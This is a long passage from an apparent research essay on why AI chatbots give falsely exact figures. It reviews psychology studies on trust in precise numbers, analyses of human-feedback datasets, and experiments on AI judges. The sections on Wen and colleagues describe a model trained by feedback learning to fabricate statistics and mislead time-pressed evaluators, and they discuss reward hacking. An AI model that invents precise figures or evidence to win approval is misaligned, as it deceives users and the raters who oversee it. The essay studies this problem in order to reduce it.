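If people trust an exact number because they infer that the speaker has evidence for it, they should trust it less when they doubt that the speaker has any. Zhang and Schwarz had 128 people read that a new type of car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the manufacturer's chief research officer had announced the date, people who read "2 years" expected any delay to last 17.6 months on average, and those who read "104 weeks" expected 9.6. When the date came from a rumour on a fan website, the averages were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

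Doubts about honesty can also stop people from giving an exact figure more weight. In an experiment, 65 people estimated when an electricity company would restore power after a cut. When the company had a reputation for trustworthiness, they put the chance of power returning on the fourth day, rather than sooner, at 49% if it promised "96 hours" and 26% if it promised "4 days". When the company had a history of falsifying its financial reports, the wording made no reliable difference.

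Each version of the power cut had only about 16 people, and failing to find an effect among so few doesn't show that there is none. The new car experiment had a similar weakness. It tested whether the wording mattered more when it came from the research officer than from the rumour. The difference passed the usual 5% threshold for ratings of punctuality but not for expected delays, where chance alone would produce so large a difference about 8% of the time. It is therefore safer to conclude that doubt weakens the cue than that doubt removes it entirely.

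### When the inference is sound

*Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) bears on whether exact answers deserve the extra trust. In the study, 40 people in Adelaide read 40 facts, each with a four-digit number that did not end in zero. After a two-minute break, they answered questions on 20 of the facts and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. About half of their answers ended in zero, so they were rounding even though none of the numbers they had read were round.

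For each person, Welsh and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how well two orderings agree. A person's more exact answers tended to be more accurate (0.22 on average) and more confident (0.42). Confidence predicted accuracy only slightly better (0.27) than exactness did, and exactness still helped predict accuracy after the researchers controlled for confidence. A correlation of 0.22 therefore justifies a preference for exact answers, but only a mild one. The correlation between exactness and accuracy may be higher when people know less, since it was 0.51 in a pilot study where 36 students answered hard questions without seeing the facts first.

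Seven of the 40 participants wrote all four digits every time. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were if anything slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these people typed more or less random final digits when they didn't know them. In the pilot work, some people seem to have run their fingers along the keyboard. Seven people are too few to prove much, but they gave 140 of the roughly 390 exact answers. Someone who received one of those exact answers from a stranger would have had a better than one in three chance that its exactness was no sign of knowledge.

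A chatbot that answers every "how many" question with a full set of digits is like one of those seven. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what this does to the cue. Imagine a listener who thinks it equally likely that a speaker has looked up a figure or is guessing. Say that people who have looked it up give an exact number 80% of the time, and people who are guessing do so 20% of the time. When the listener hears an exact number, the chance that the speaker looked it up becomes

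0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If a chatbot gives exact numbers 95% of the time when it has good grounds and 85% of the time when it has none, the same formula gives about a 53% chance that an exact number is well grounded, so the listener has learned almost nothing from the exactness. But someone who judges the chatbot as they would a person will still feel 80% sure.

People are less likely to give an exact figure when they don't know it, partly because inventing one feels dishonest and friends remember who was wrong. A language model is penalized for a false figure only if somebody built a penalty into its training. One would have to measure how far a given model's use of exact figures depends on the information it has.

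Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and take a round number too literally. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed an older dataset in which 123 oil industry professionals gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the truth. Only 42% of the ranges did. But almost all the ranges had round endpoints, and someone who says "100 to 500" may mean "about 100 to about 500". When the researchers extended each end by half its rounding unit to allow for this, so that 100 to 500 became 50 to 550, the share rose to 51%. The professionals were still overconfident, but less so than they appear when their ranges are read literally.

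### What experts make of a very exact price

Much of the research on exact numbers concerns haggling. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In 2008 Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy reported that estimates stay closer to exact anchors than to round ones. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of their work, which confirmed the main effect but did not find an interaction reported in the original.

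*The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 49 studies published on the question by March 2016 had found that more exact numbers influenced people more. Nearly all had used amateurs. The paper's own five experiments, with 1,320 people, included professionals as well. In one, 230 amateurs and 223 estate agents saw the same house with an asking price that varied in precision, from a round €980,000 to a figure given to the cent, such as €981,218.37, and then stated the most they would pay.

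The amateurs' fitted limit rose by about €29,500 with each extra exact digit in the price, from about €602,000 at two digits to €779,000 at eight. The agents' fitted curve peaks at about €724,000 with just under five digits, then falls to €616,000, below where it began. An experiment with jewellers and a diamond necklace found the same rise and fall. The evidence that the two groups' curves differ in shape is weaker than the evidence for each curve separately, because that comparison just missed the 5% significance threshold in both experiments.

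Experts and amateurs judged the seller differently. Participants rated whether the seller knew the property's value and had researched it, and those ratings accounted statistically for the rise among amateurs and the rise and fall among agents. The results favour the conversational account of anchoring over a rival that doesn't involve judging the seller, in which an exact price makes people think in smaller steps and so stay close to it. If the rival were right, experts and amateurs should have reacted alike, but they didn't. The step sizes in their counteroffers also didn't explain the results.

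It might seem that expertise simply means knowing more about houses or necklaces. To check, the researchers went to garages and dealerships and compared mechanics, who know cars but seldom haggle over them, with salespeople, who do both. The 179 participants considered a year-old Peugeot, and these were the average limits on what they would pay:

| Seller's opening price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
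|---|---|---|
| Round (€28,000) | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| Moderately exact (such as €28,170) | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| To the cent (such as €28,162.37) | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| To the cent, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The salespeople were protected because they knew how sellers normally talk, and a seller who opens with 37 cents doesn't sound like one who knows the trade. The mechanics' knowledge of cars didn't give them this protection. Similarly, a historian of dock strikes might distrust "1,847" without knowing the right figure, because accounts from 1911 tend to count strikers in round hundreds. Most people who ask a chatbot about the strike don't know that.

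The last row of the table is the most worrying for chatbots. The seller said he had adjusted an expert's appraisal for dealer inspections, a small scratch on the mudguard and the car's long-distance use. These reasons could not account for the 37 cents, but they raised the salespeople's limit by about €2,400, or 0.84 standard deviations, and reversed most of the harm done by the overly precise price. Chatbots can give similar reasons with every figure, and experts who would distrust a bare number may be less suspicious when it comes with a few plausible adjustments.

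Lee, Loschelder and colleagues found in *Too precise to pursue* that people are less inclined to start negotiating with someone who opens with an exact price, because that person seems inflexible. This drawback probably doesn't carry over to factual answers, because a chatbot that gives the height of a mountain isn't making a demand the reader might want to negotiate.

### The same number from different speakers

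Exact numbers also affect how people see the speaker. *Context, precision, and social perception* compares describing the same trip as "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "about fifty minutes". In its two experiments, whether the speaker used an exact or an approximate form affected listeners' ratings of the speaker's status and of how much solidarity the speaker showed. The setting of the conversation changed those effects, so an exact figure that suits a meeting may sound fussy in a casual chat.

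People's impression of a speaker also affects how exactly they interpret a number. In *Imprecise personae*, participants picked the picture that matched what a speaker had said, for example that a price was $200. They took the number more literally when the speaker came across as nerdy than as chill. Users probably see a chatbot as nerdy, so they may read even its round numbers as exact. If so, a developer who wants the chatbot to express doubt would do better to have it write "about 1,800" than to rely on rounding alone.

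*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* says that listeners may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted to them. Most readers don't know how precisely an obscure fact can be known, so they may not notice, or object to, needless digits.

### Calculations as decoration

Made-up calculations might persuade people for a different reason than over-exact facts do. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and presented a mathematical model with its equation. The equation's symbols referred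 to nothing in either abstract.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the nonsense equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. That is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and with 200 participants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points. It varied greatly with people's training:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
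| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training give an equation the benefit of the doubt because they can't evaluate it. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and mathematicians may differ from other graduates in ways besides their training.

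Nobody seems to have published a replication of Eriksson's experiment. In the most similar study, from 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink told 57 people about a drug and showed half of them its chemical formula. According to Medical Xpress (2014), those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours and the others for 3.8. The article calls this an increase of 56.8%, which is more precise than a sample of 57 people can justify. Tal and Wansink also reported that a trivial graph made readers believe more strongly in a drug. FORRT's *Blinded with science* lists one attempt to replicate this finding, by Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen, which failed.

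Dragicevic and Jansen ran four experiments, all on charts, so the formula result remains untested. They were following up a more charitable explanation, that a chart might help readers judge how well the drug works. According to *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, Aviz's page with their materials, the experiments together suggest that the chart did aid understanding.

The same could be true of a chatbot's calculations. Readers can at least see the five assumptions behind the office chair total, and someone who knows offices could object to the 31% of chairs replaced each year, whereas the nonsense equation gave readers nothing to object to. A calculation that people can follow may therefore both inform and mislead them. An experiment would have to separate these effects, for instance by comparing the full working with a version that rounds every step.

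### When the speaker is a machine

According to the conversational account, listeners take an exact number as a sign of evidence because they assume the speaker chose how exact to be. A calculator makes no such choice, so the account predicts that its exact numbers shouldn't have the same effect. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) tested this in *The power of precise numbers* with 112 people online. Each learned that a DVD drive sold for $30 or for $29.75, and estimated what the shop had paid for it.

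When the price came from a retailer, people estimated that the shop's cost was $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the exact one, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. Other participants watched a program simulate fetching prices from three shops and averaging them. Their estimates were $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, so the extra digits had no visible effect.

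The groups were again small, so this apparently good news is uncertain. With about 28 people in each group, the results from the program are compatible with anything from an effect of about $3.30 in the wrong direction to one of $2.30 in the expected direction. They rule out an effect as large as the retailer's $3.50, but not an effect half that size.

Later work on AI suggests the opposite. In *When do you trust AI*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) ran five studies in which consumers received information from an AI in a precise or an imprecise form. The precise form led to better evaluations and stronger intentions to act on them. In three of the studies, trust statistically accounted for the difference. The advantage also depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the products it recommended. These were marketing studies, and customers can often judge a product for themselves,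 but people who ask about an obscure strike have no such check.

The two findings may be compatible. An average of three prices nearly always comes out in odd cents, so people had no reason to read anything into the 75 cents in $29.75. A recommendation is more like advice, and people may treat a machine that gives advice as a speaker with reasons. A chatbot is more like a speaker than either machine in those experiments. It writes in full sentences, answers follow-up questions and apologises for its mistakes, which invites people to apply the rules of conversation to it. The cue probably does work for chatbots, but none of these experiments tested a chatbot answering factual questions.

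Such a test would be simple to design. Readers would see answers to questions they can't look up, with versions that differ only in their digits, and the researchers would attribute the same text to a person, a calculator or a chatbot. Some of the exact figures should be false, and readers should bet money on the answers, because they risk nothing by saying how confident somebody sounds. Comparing messages that contain many factual claims with messages that contain few would not be enough, since the fuller messages also give readers more reasons to change their minds.

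The study would have to be large. If the effect is about as small as that of the nonsense equation, 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need about 390 readers for each version of an answer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether an effect of that size appears when the answer comes from a person but not when it comes from a chatbot would take about 780 readers in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. Few psychology laboratories recruit that many people for one experiment, but it is a small number for a company with millions of users.

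A useful study would also follow the same readers for several weeks. People who see a chatbot give four digits on every subject, even when they know its answer is wrong, have reason to stop treating its digits as a sign of knowledge. The effect of exact numbers should then fade for that chatbot if the conversational account is right, but not if exact numbers work by making people think in smaller steps.

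## Whether human raters reward exact numbers

For the approval view to hold, raters must not only find exact numbers believable but also choose answers because of them, often enough for a reward model to learn the preference. Most people in the laboratory studies judged a single number or price, but a rater usually compares two whole answers that differ in many ways. Stronger preferences for length, tidy layout or a friendly tone could easily outweigh a preference for exact figures.

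In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven public collections of raters' choices for patterns. Earlier studies had mostly picked a trait in advance, such as politeness, and measured whether raters liked it. Movva and colleagues used a program to find the traits, so their results can include preferences that nobody had thought to look for.

### Finding the traits that raters choose

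To compare two answers to the same prompt, the researchers first use a standard program to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, then subtract one list from the other. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, with about four active for any one pair. This restriction encourages each feature to capture something that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using bullet points where the other uses paragraphs.

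At this stage a feature is a column of numbers. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description of how the two answers differ. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the labels don't correlate with its values.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

Pr(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ)).

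Here z is how much more strongly answer A shows the feature than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ matters because raters often prefer longer answers, and longer answers have more room for numbers.

Movva and colleagues report the results as changes in win rate. Each change is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it shows a feature more than the other answer does, minus its chance when it shows the feature less, with length held constant. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a change of −14 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other wins 57%.

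### Raters dislike non-answers

The results most relevant to numbers come from four of the collections. HH-RLHF, from 2022, is an early set of conversations with an AI assistant. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to 21 models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. The Reddit data consists of comments, with upvotes in place of ratings.

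| Data | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Includes specific, actionable details | +6 | 5% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
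| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Reddit | Omits measurements, exact data and external links | +7 | 10% |

Many of the features in these collections may be noise. After a correction for the number of tests, 15 of the 24 features in HH-RLHF predicted the raters' choices, as did 13 of 23 in PRISM, 12 of 25 in the Reddit data and 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena.

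The penalties for uncertainty are large by the standards of feedback training. In reward-model units, a 14-point change is worth about 0.28 and a 21-point change about 0.43. The hypothetical raters who chose the more exact answer in 55 of 100 pairs gave exactness a bonus of only 0.2.

A chatbot can avoid such a penalty by answering "1,847 dockers", but "about 1,800 dockers" would probably avoid it too, which fits the by-product view. Other results suggest that raters tolerate a hedge if it comes with an answer. In the Community Alignment collection, answers that depended on the user's preferences and circumstances did about as well as definite recommendations (+1). In PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety, tentative wording did not count against an answer either (+3), although definite guidance did better than hedging or refusing (+9).

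However, a reward model may be worse than a person at telling a hedge from a non-answer. Movva and colleagues warn that the HH-RLHF raters may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, while a model trained on their choices may just learn to avoid expressing uncertainty. The cautious framing in Chatbot Arena includes disclaimers, hypotheticals and claims attributed to others. "Surviving accounts put the number at nearly two thousand" is the most honest answer about the strike, and it is a claim of this last kind. If a reward model treats such attribution as noncommittal, a bare "1,847" will score higher even though no rater cares about the digits.

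Raters agree about directness more than about most things. In Community Alignment, where many people rated enough conversations to reveal their individual tastes, Movva and colleagues estimate that only 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists. The same kind of calculation, applied to their figures for direct and concrete suggestions, implies that about 96% of raters favour such suggestions. A developer who wanted raters to reward "I don't know" would therefore be going against the preferences of nearly all of them, at least on questions like these.

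### The one result about numbers

Movva and colleagues list 160 features with reliable descriptions across the seven collections. Only one mentions exact data. Reddit comments did better when they left out measurements, exact data and links, which counts against the view that raters reward exact numbers.

This effect doesn't show that people dislike exact numbers. It is only joint ninth in size among the 25 Reddit features, of which 12 passed the significance test. The feature also combines three traits. Suppose that half of the comments with this feature contained only a link and the other half only a measurement. If links lost 20 points and measurements gained 6, the feature would show an average loss of 7 points even though people liked measurements.

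Relevance could also explain it. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though three quarters of the raters describe themselves as politically left or centre. They lost because the emphasis was beside the point. In one example, someone asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer opens by saying that sustainability should come first. Reddit users who want advice may find a comment full of measurements just as irrelevant, but someone who asks how many dockers joined a strike does want a number.

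The other 159 descriptions don't mention numbers, but that isn't strong evidence that raters are indifferent to them. An answer with "1,847" and an answer with "about 1,800" mean almost the same thing, so their lists of 1,536 numbers are probably almost identical, which leaves little difference for the method to detect. The 32 features also can't cover everything that influences raters. In HH-RLHF, they predict choices better than chance, but by only 30% of the margin that an ordinary reward model achieves. Numbers in the answers may be among the other influences on those raters.

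A more serious limitation is that Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, and kept only the doubtful cases. This was reasonable because correctness may largely determine which answer raters choose on such questions, and their method can't detect it. But it also removes most of the questions on which false precision matters, because a question such as how many people joined a strike has a correct answer even if nobody can find it.

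The results are also correlations. Raters may have been reacting to other faults in answers that deflect. This matters less for what training teaches because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a pattern in the choices whether or not the pattern caused them. If well-researched answers tend to contain exact figures, and raters choose those answers for their research, a reward model may still score answers with exact figures higher.

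Some Community Alignment raters wrote short explanations, which offer a few hints. In one published example, the rater praised a plan for a 20-minute play or film as the most structured response. The plan gave the introduction 2 minutes, the inciting incident 2, the rising action 8, the climax 4 and the resolution 4. In another, the rater liked the list format of a cycling route with daily rides of 40 to 60 miles. Both answers were full of numbers, but the raters gave layout as the reason and didn't mention the numbers, which may have helped to make the answers look organised.

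### Evaluators who run out of time

Analyzing raters' past choices can't show what happens when a model trains on them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues made the best-known attempt to test this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of feedback training, makes wrong answers more convincing. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was small even by 2024 standards.

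The model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. Each evaluator saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes.

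Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other using a reward model trained on general Chatbot Arena votes. They then measured the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward model | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
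| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved its answers more often. With the first reward model, their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. Wrong answers from a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

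Wen and colleagues read the arguments and identified invented evidence as one of the model's tactics. The model had made up evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Its other tactics were selective quotation, more consistent arguments and subtler errors about cause and effect.

In one example, the question was about redirecting funds towards open access journals, which anyone can read without paying. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the option that publishers would gain funds. The untrained version gave a general argument about costs and subscriptions. The trained version gave what looked like two quotations, citing gains of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, $16 billion for the American one and $25.8 million for Australia. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics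 indicate that the answer is correct."

Wen and colleagues describe this statistical evidence as fabricated, and simple arithmetic shows that part of it is wrong. The argument equates $25.8 million with 0.03% of Australia's annual output, which would make the whole economy worth $86 billion. In 2008 it was worth more than ten times that. A gain to the national economy also doesn't show that publishers would have more money. The evaluator seems to have accepted the figures as support without considering what they measured.

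This is the clearest case of a person crediting statistics in a wrong AI answer, but it is only one case. Wen and colleagues didn't count how many of the convincing arguments contained figures or show evaluators the same argument with the figures rounded or removed, so statistics might explain much of the 24-point rise in the false positive rate or almost none of it.

### A flaw in the training

The larger result has also been challenged. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that when they tried to build on the experiment, each of their trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of its usual length. In some 86 to 88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information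 to answer the question, and the reward model wasn't given the passage at all. Without that information, training could only improve how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passages to both Llama 3.1 and the reward model, and let Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. They take this as evidence that a model with access to the truth learns to use it, because giving correct answers helps it sound correct.

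Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, and this didn't happen, though accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern had therefore partly depended on the older model or on the lack of reasoning. This is weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks, because a model that is guessing between two options has little accuracy to lose, and its arguments may still become more convincing. Checking this would have required human raters, and the researchers didn't rerun the human part of the study.

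*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team defended its choices. The team wrote that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document.

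The critics are right that this is a poor model of ordinary training, in which developers would try to give both models the information they need. But the defence has some force on false precision, because the faulty set-up closely resembles the dock strike example, where neither the chatbot nor its evaluators can consult the records. It suggests that feedback training can reward invention when neither side has the facts, while the repaired version suggests that accuracy earns more reward when the facts are available. How much false precision this produces depends on what share of training questions are like the one about the strike, which neither team measured.

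Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice. They have milder doubts about the other half of the experiment, in which models wrote computer programs and the false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

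### What raters say they value

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what the PRISM participants said they wanted with what they rewarded. Before talking to any model, 1,396 people rated the importance of various qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6 and far ahead of creativity at 69.8. The participants then rated 29,347 responses.

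Chen and colleagues measured twelve properties of each response from its text. Seven stood in for the qualities in the survey, and the other five were features the survey hadn't asked about. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the seven stand-ins were. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong in it, but they didn't favour the responses that scored higher on the text measure of that quality.

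To explain this, Chen and colleagues use the lens model, an old idea from psychology. A judge can't observe a quality such as factuality directly and has to infer it from visible cues, so someone who wants facts may still reward a response that only looks factual. When the participants explained their choices, they rated factuality 79.4 out of 100 on average as a reason, but that rating reflects how factual the response seemed to them. No measure based on the text alone can show whether the response was true.

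An exact number could be one of those cues. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Tom Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Exact figures often sound assertive, but assertiveness depends mostly on wording, so this finding can't replace a test of exact figures.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Participants' relative priorities in the survey didn't predict the weight they gave to length. A developer who wants to know whether raters reward exact numbers would therefore learn little by asking them whether they value accuracy, since nearly everybody does. The developer would learn more by showing raters a particular answer and asking whether they would have preferred a rounder figure.

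Some developers already ask raters for reasons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, raters had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. With three retained judgements per comparison, the collection has more than 120,000 justifications. Searching them for remarks about figures, statistics or failed fact checks would show how often raters notice numbers. It wouldn't show how often numbers sway raters without their noticing, as may have happened with the rater who admired the 20-minute plan.

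### Instructions for figures that nobody can check

Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the internet, for instance to check claims, and banned them from using language models. They also hired specialists, such as people with relevant degrees for scientific questions. These measures protect against invented figures much better than having raters spend three minutes on a long passage.

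The way the team combined the judgements may undo some of it. Three to five people judged each comparison, and the team kept the three judgements that agreed most. Suppose five raters see an answer with a false but plausible figure, and each has a one in ten chance of checking it. Those who check reject the answer, and the rest prefer it. At least one rater will catch the error about 41% of the time. But if only one or two catch it, the team drops their judgements, because the other raters all agree. The error counts only if three or more raters catch it, which happens less than 1% of the time.

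With only three raters, a strong dissent makes the disagreement so large that the team discards the comparison. A rater can also remove the comparison by marking both answers as invalid. In either case, the reward model doesn't learn to favour the false figure, but it doesn't learn to penalise it either. The filter is meant to remove careless judgements, but it can also remove a careful one if no other rater was careful. A simple fix would be to keep a dissent whenever the rater links to a source.

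A search can also be inconclusive. A careful rater might search for ten minutes about the dock strike and find only "nearly two thousand", which neither confirms nor refutes 1,847. No known published instructions tell raters what to do in this situation, although large developers keep many of their guidelines private.

In the *LLMPEDIA* audit, auditors confirmed 56% of the claims on the most obscure topics and refuted less than 2%. Raters told to reject only what they can refute would penalise fewer than one in fifty such claims, so a chatbot could invent obscure figures with little risk of being penalised. Raters told to reject whatever they can't confirm would penalise 44%, including many claims that are true, which would discourage a model from sharing real but obscure knowledge.

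A better rule would have raters compare the figure with the best source they can find. If the source says "nearly two thousand", an answer that says the same should be rated above one that says 1,847, unless the second answer cites its own source. To apply this rule, raters need to know how precise the available evidence is, but not how many dockers actually joined the strike. This would cost more than asking raters which answer they like, because they would have to search for a source.

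### An experiment that varies only the digits

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which raters choose between AI answers that differ only in how exact their numbers are.

A suitable experiment would use questions with answers that the researchers know and the raters don't. Suppose that a payroll has turned up which lists 1,812 strikers among a port's 2,500 dockers. The researchers could write eight versions of one sentence and keep the rest of the answer the same:

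| How the answer puts it | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1,812 dockers | 2,347 dockers |
| Rounded | about 1,800 dockers | about 2,300 dockers |
| Range | 1,700 to 1,900 dockers | 2,200 to 2,400 dockers |
| No number | most of the port's dockers | a small minority of the port's dockers |

Half of the raters would have to choose quickly, and the other half would get the payroll and enough time to read it. The first group's choices would show whether hurried raters prefer "2,347" to "about 2,300", as the approval view predicts and the by-product view does not. Comparing the two groups would show how much of any preference remains when raters can check the figure.

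A ninth version should say 1,847. That figure is close to the truth, but its last two digits are wrong, so it is a better example of false precision than 2,347. Although "about 1,800" is true and 1,847 is false, a rater who checks the payroll may forgive an error of 35 dockers, much as people forgave the narrow estimate of UN membership. If so, checking would remove large inventions but leave small ones, and a chatbot could keep adding digits to roughly correct figures.

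Some raters should score the answers one at a time, because a direct comparison draws attention to the digits. A rater who sees "1,847" next to "about 1,800" may start to wonder where the 47 came from. Comparison can also expose invention when a chatbot writes two answers and invents a different figure for each, since the rater can see that at least one must be wrong. The rater gets no such warning when an exact figure is paired with a vague phrase, so an invented number probably helps an answer most in that kind of pair.

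To detect a preference of 55 to 45 with 80% probability, the researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons between the exact and rounded versions. To test whether a preference of that size disappears when raters have time to check, they would need about 1,570 comparisons in each group. Including true and false versions of both the exact and rounded answers brings the total to roughly 6,300, about 5% of the judgements retained in HelpSteer3. The researchers should spread the comparisons over many questions and raters, because results from a single question would mostly reflect opinions about its subject.

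A rougher test needs no new raters. Movva and colleagues also had a language model compare 10,000 random pairs of answers in each of several collections and mark which answer showed a given trait more strongly. Someone could do the same for granularity, using factual questions that the original study removed. They would keep only pairs in which both answers give a number for the same quantity, and control for length and, where possible, correctness. The pairs might still differ in other ways, but both answers would at least be direct.

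## Whether reward models and AI judges credit numbers

Reward models and AI judges grade most of a chatbot's answers in training, so whether they credit exact numbers may matter more than whether people do. Nobody seems to have published a test of graders that varies only the digits in an answer. In the closest large experiment, Pradhan and Goley ran more than a million trials to see whether impossible statistics in a source give it more influence over models that read it.

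### An analyst with impossible statistics

Each trial is an invented workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number and somebody asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. In one scenario, investors want to know what share of its customers a company keeps, and a senior partner, a bank, an in-house analyst and one of the company's customers each give a figure. The other two scenarios are about the return on an advertising campaign and how common a disease is in a county.

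Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst presented the figure. Some versions of the message gave only the figure. Others also described a sensible method, such as a model built on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts, with valid statistics, impossible ones or none. The rest gave jargon unrelated to the task as the method.

They measured how far the model relied on the analyst with an index:

reliance = (estimate − consensus) / (analyst's figure − consensus).

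The consensus is the average of the other sources. If they give 45%, 48% and 45%, the consensus is 46%. If the analyst says 75%, a model scores 0 for answering 46%, 0.5 for 60.5% and 1 for 75%.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the models' reliance further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase, averaged across the three scenarios and six models (three versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1, all since superseded). Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics, so the figure should have been zero or less.

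The average covers three different kinds of impossibility. The investment scenario used the interval of 74.97% to 75.03% for 2,400 accounts, along with a tiny p-value.

In the marketing scenario, the interval was reasonable but the p-value was 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the campaign had no effect. The experiment covered 14 regions, and one way to calculate a p-value is to consider all 3,432 ways of picking seven of them to see the adverts. The actual selection always counts as extreme, so this method can't give a p-value lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

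In the health scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between the model's output and other data. Both measurements are noisy, which limits how closely they can agree. Pradhan and Goley put this limit at a correlation of about 0.75, and the highest published correlation for such data at about 0.87.

A second measure separates the scenarios. It takes the change in the estimate when a source switches from a high figure to a low one, and divides it by the total for all four sources. If a model weighted the sources equally, each would have a 25% share of the influence. These are the analyst's shares, averaged over the six models:

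| Analyst's message | Investment | Marketing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Sensible method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Sensible method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Sensible method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

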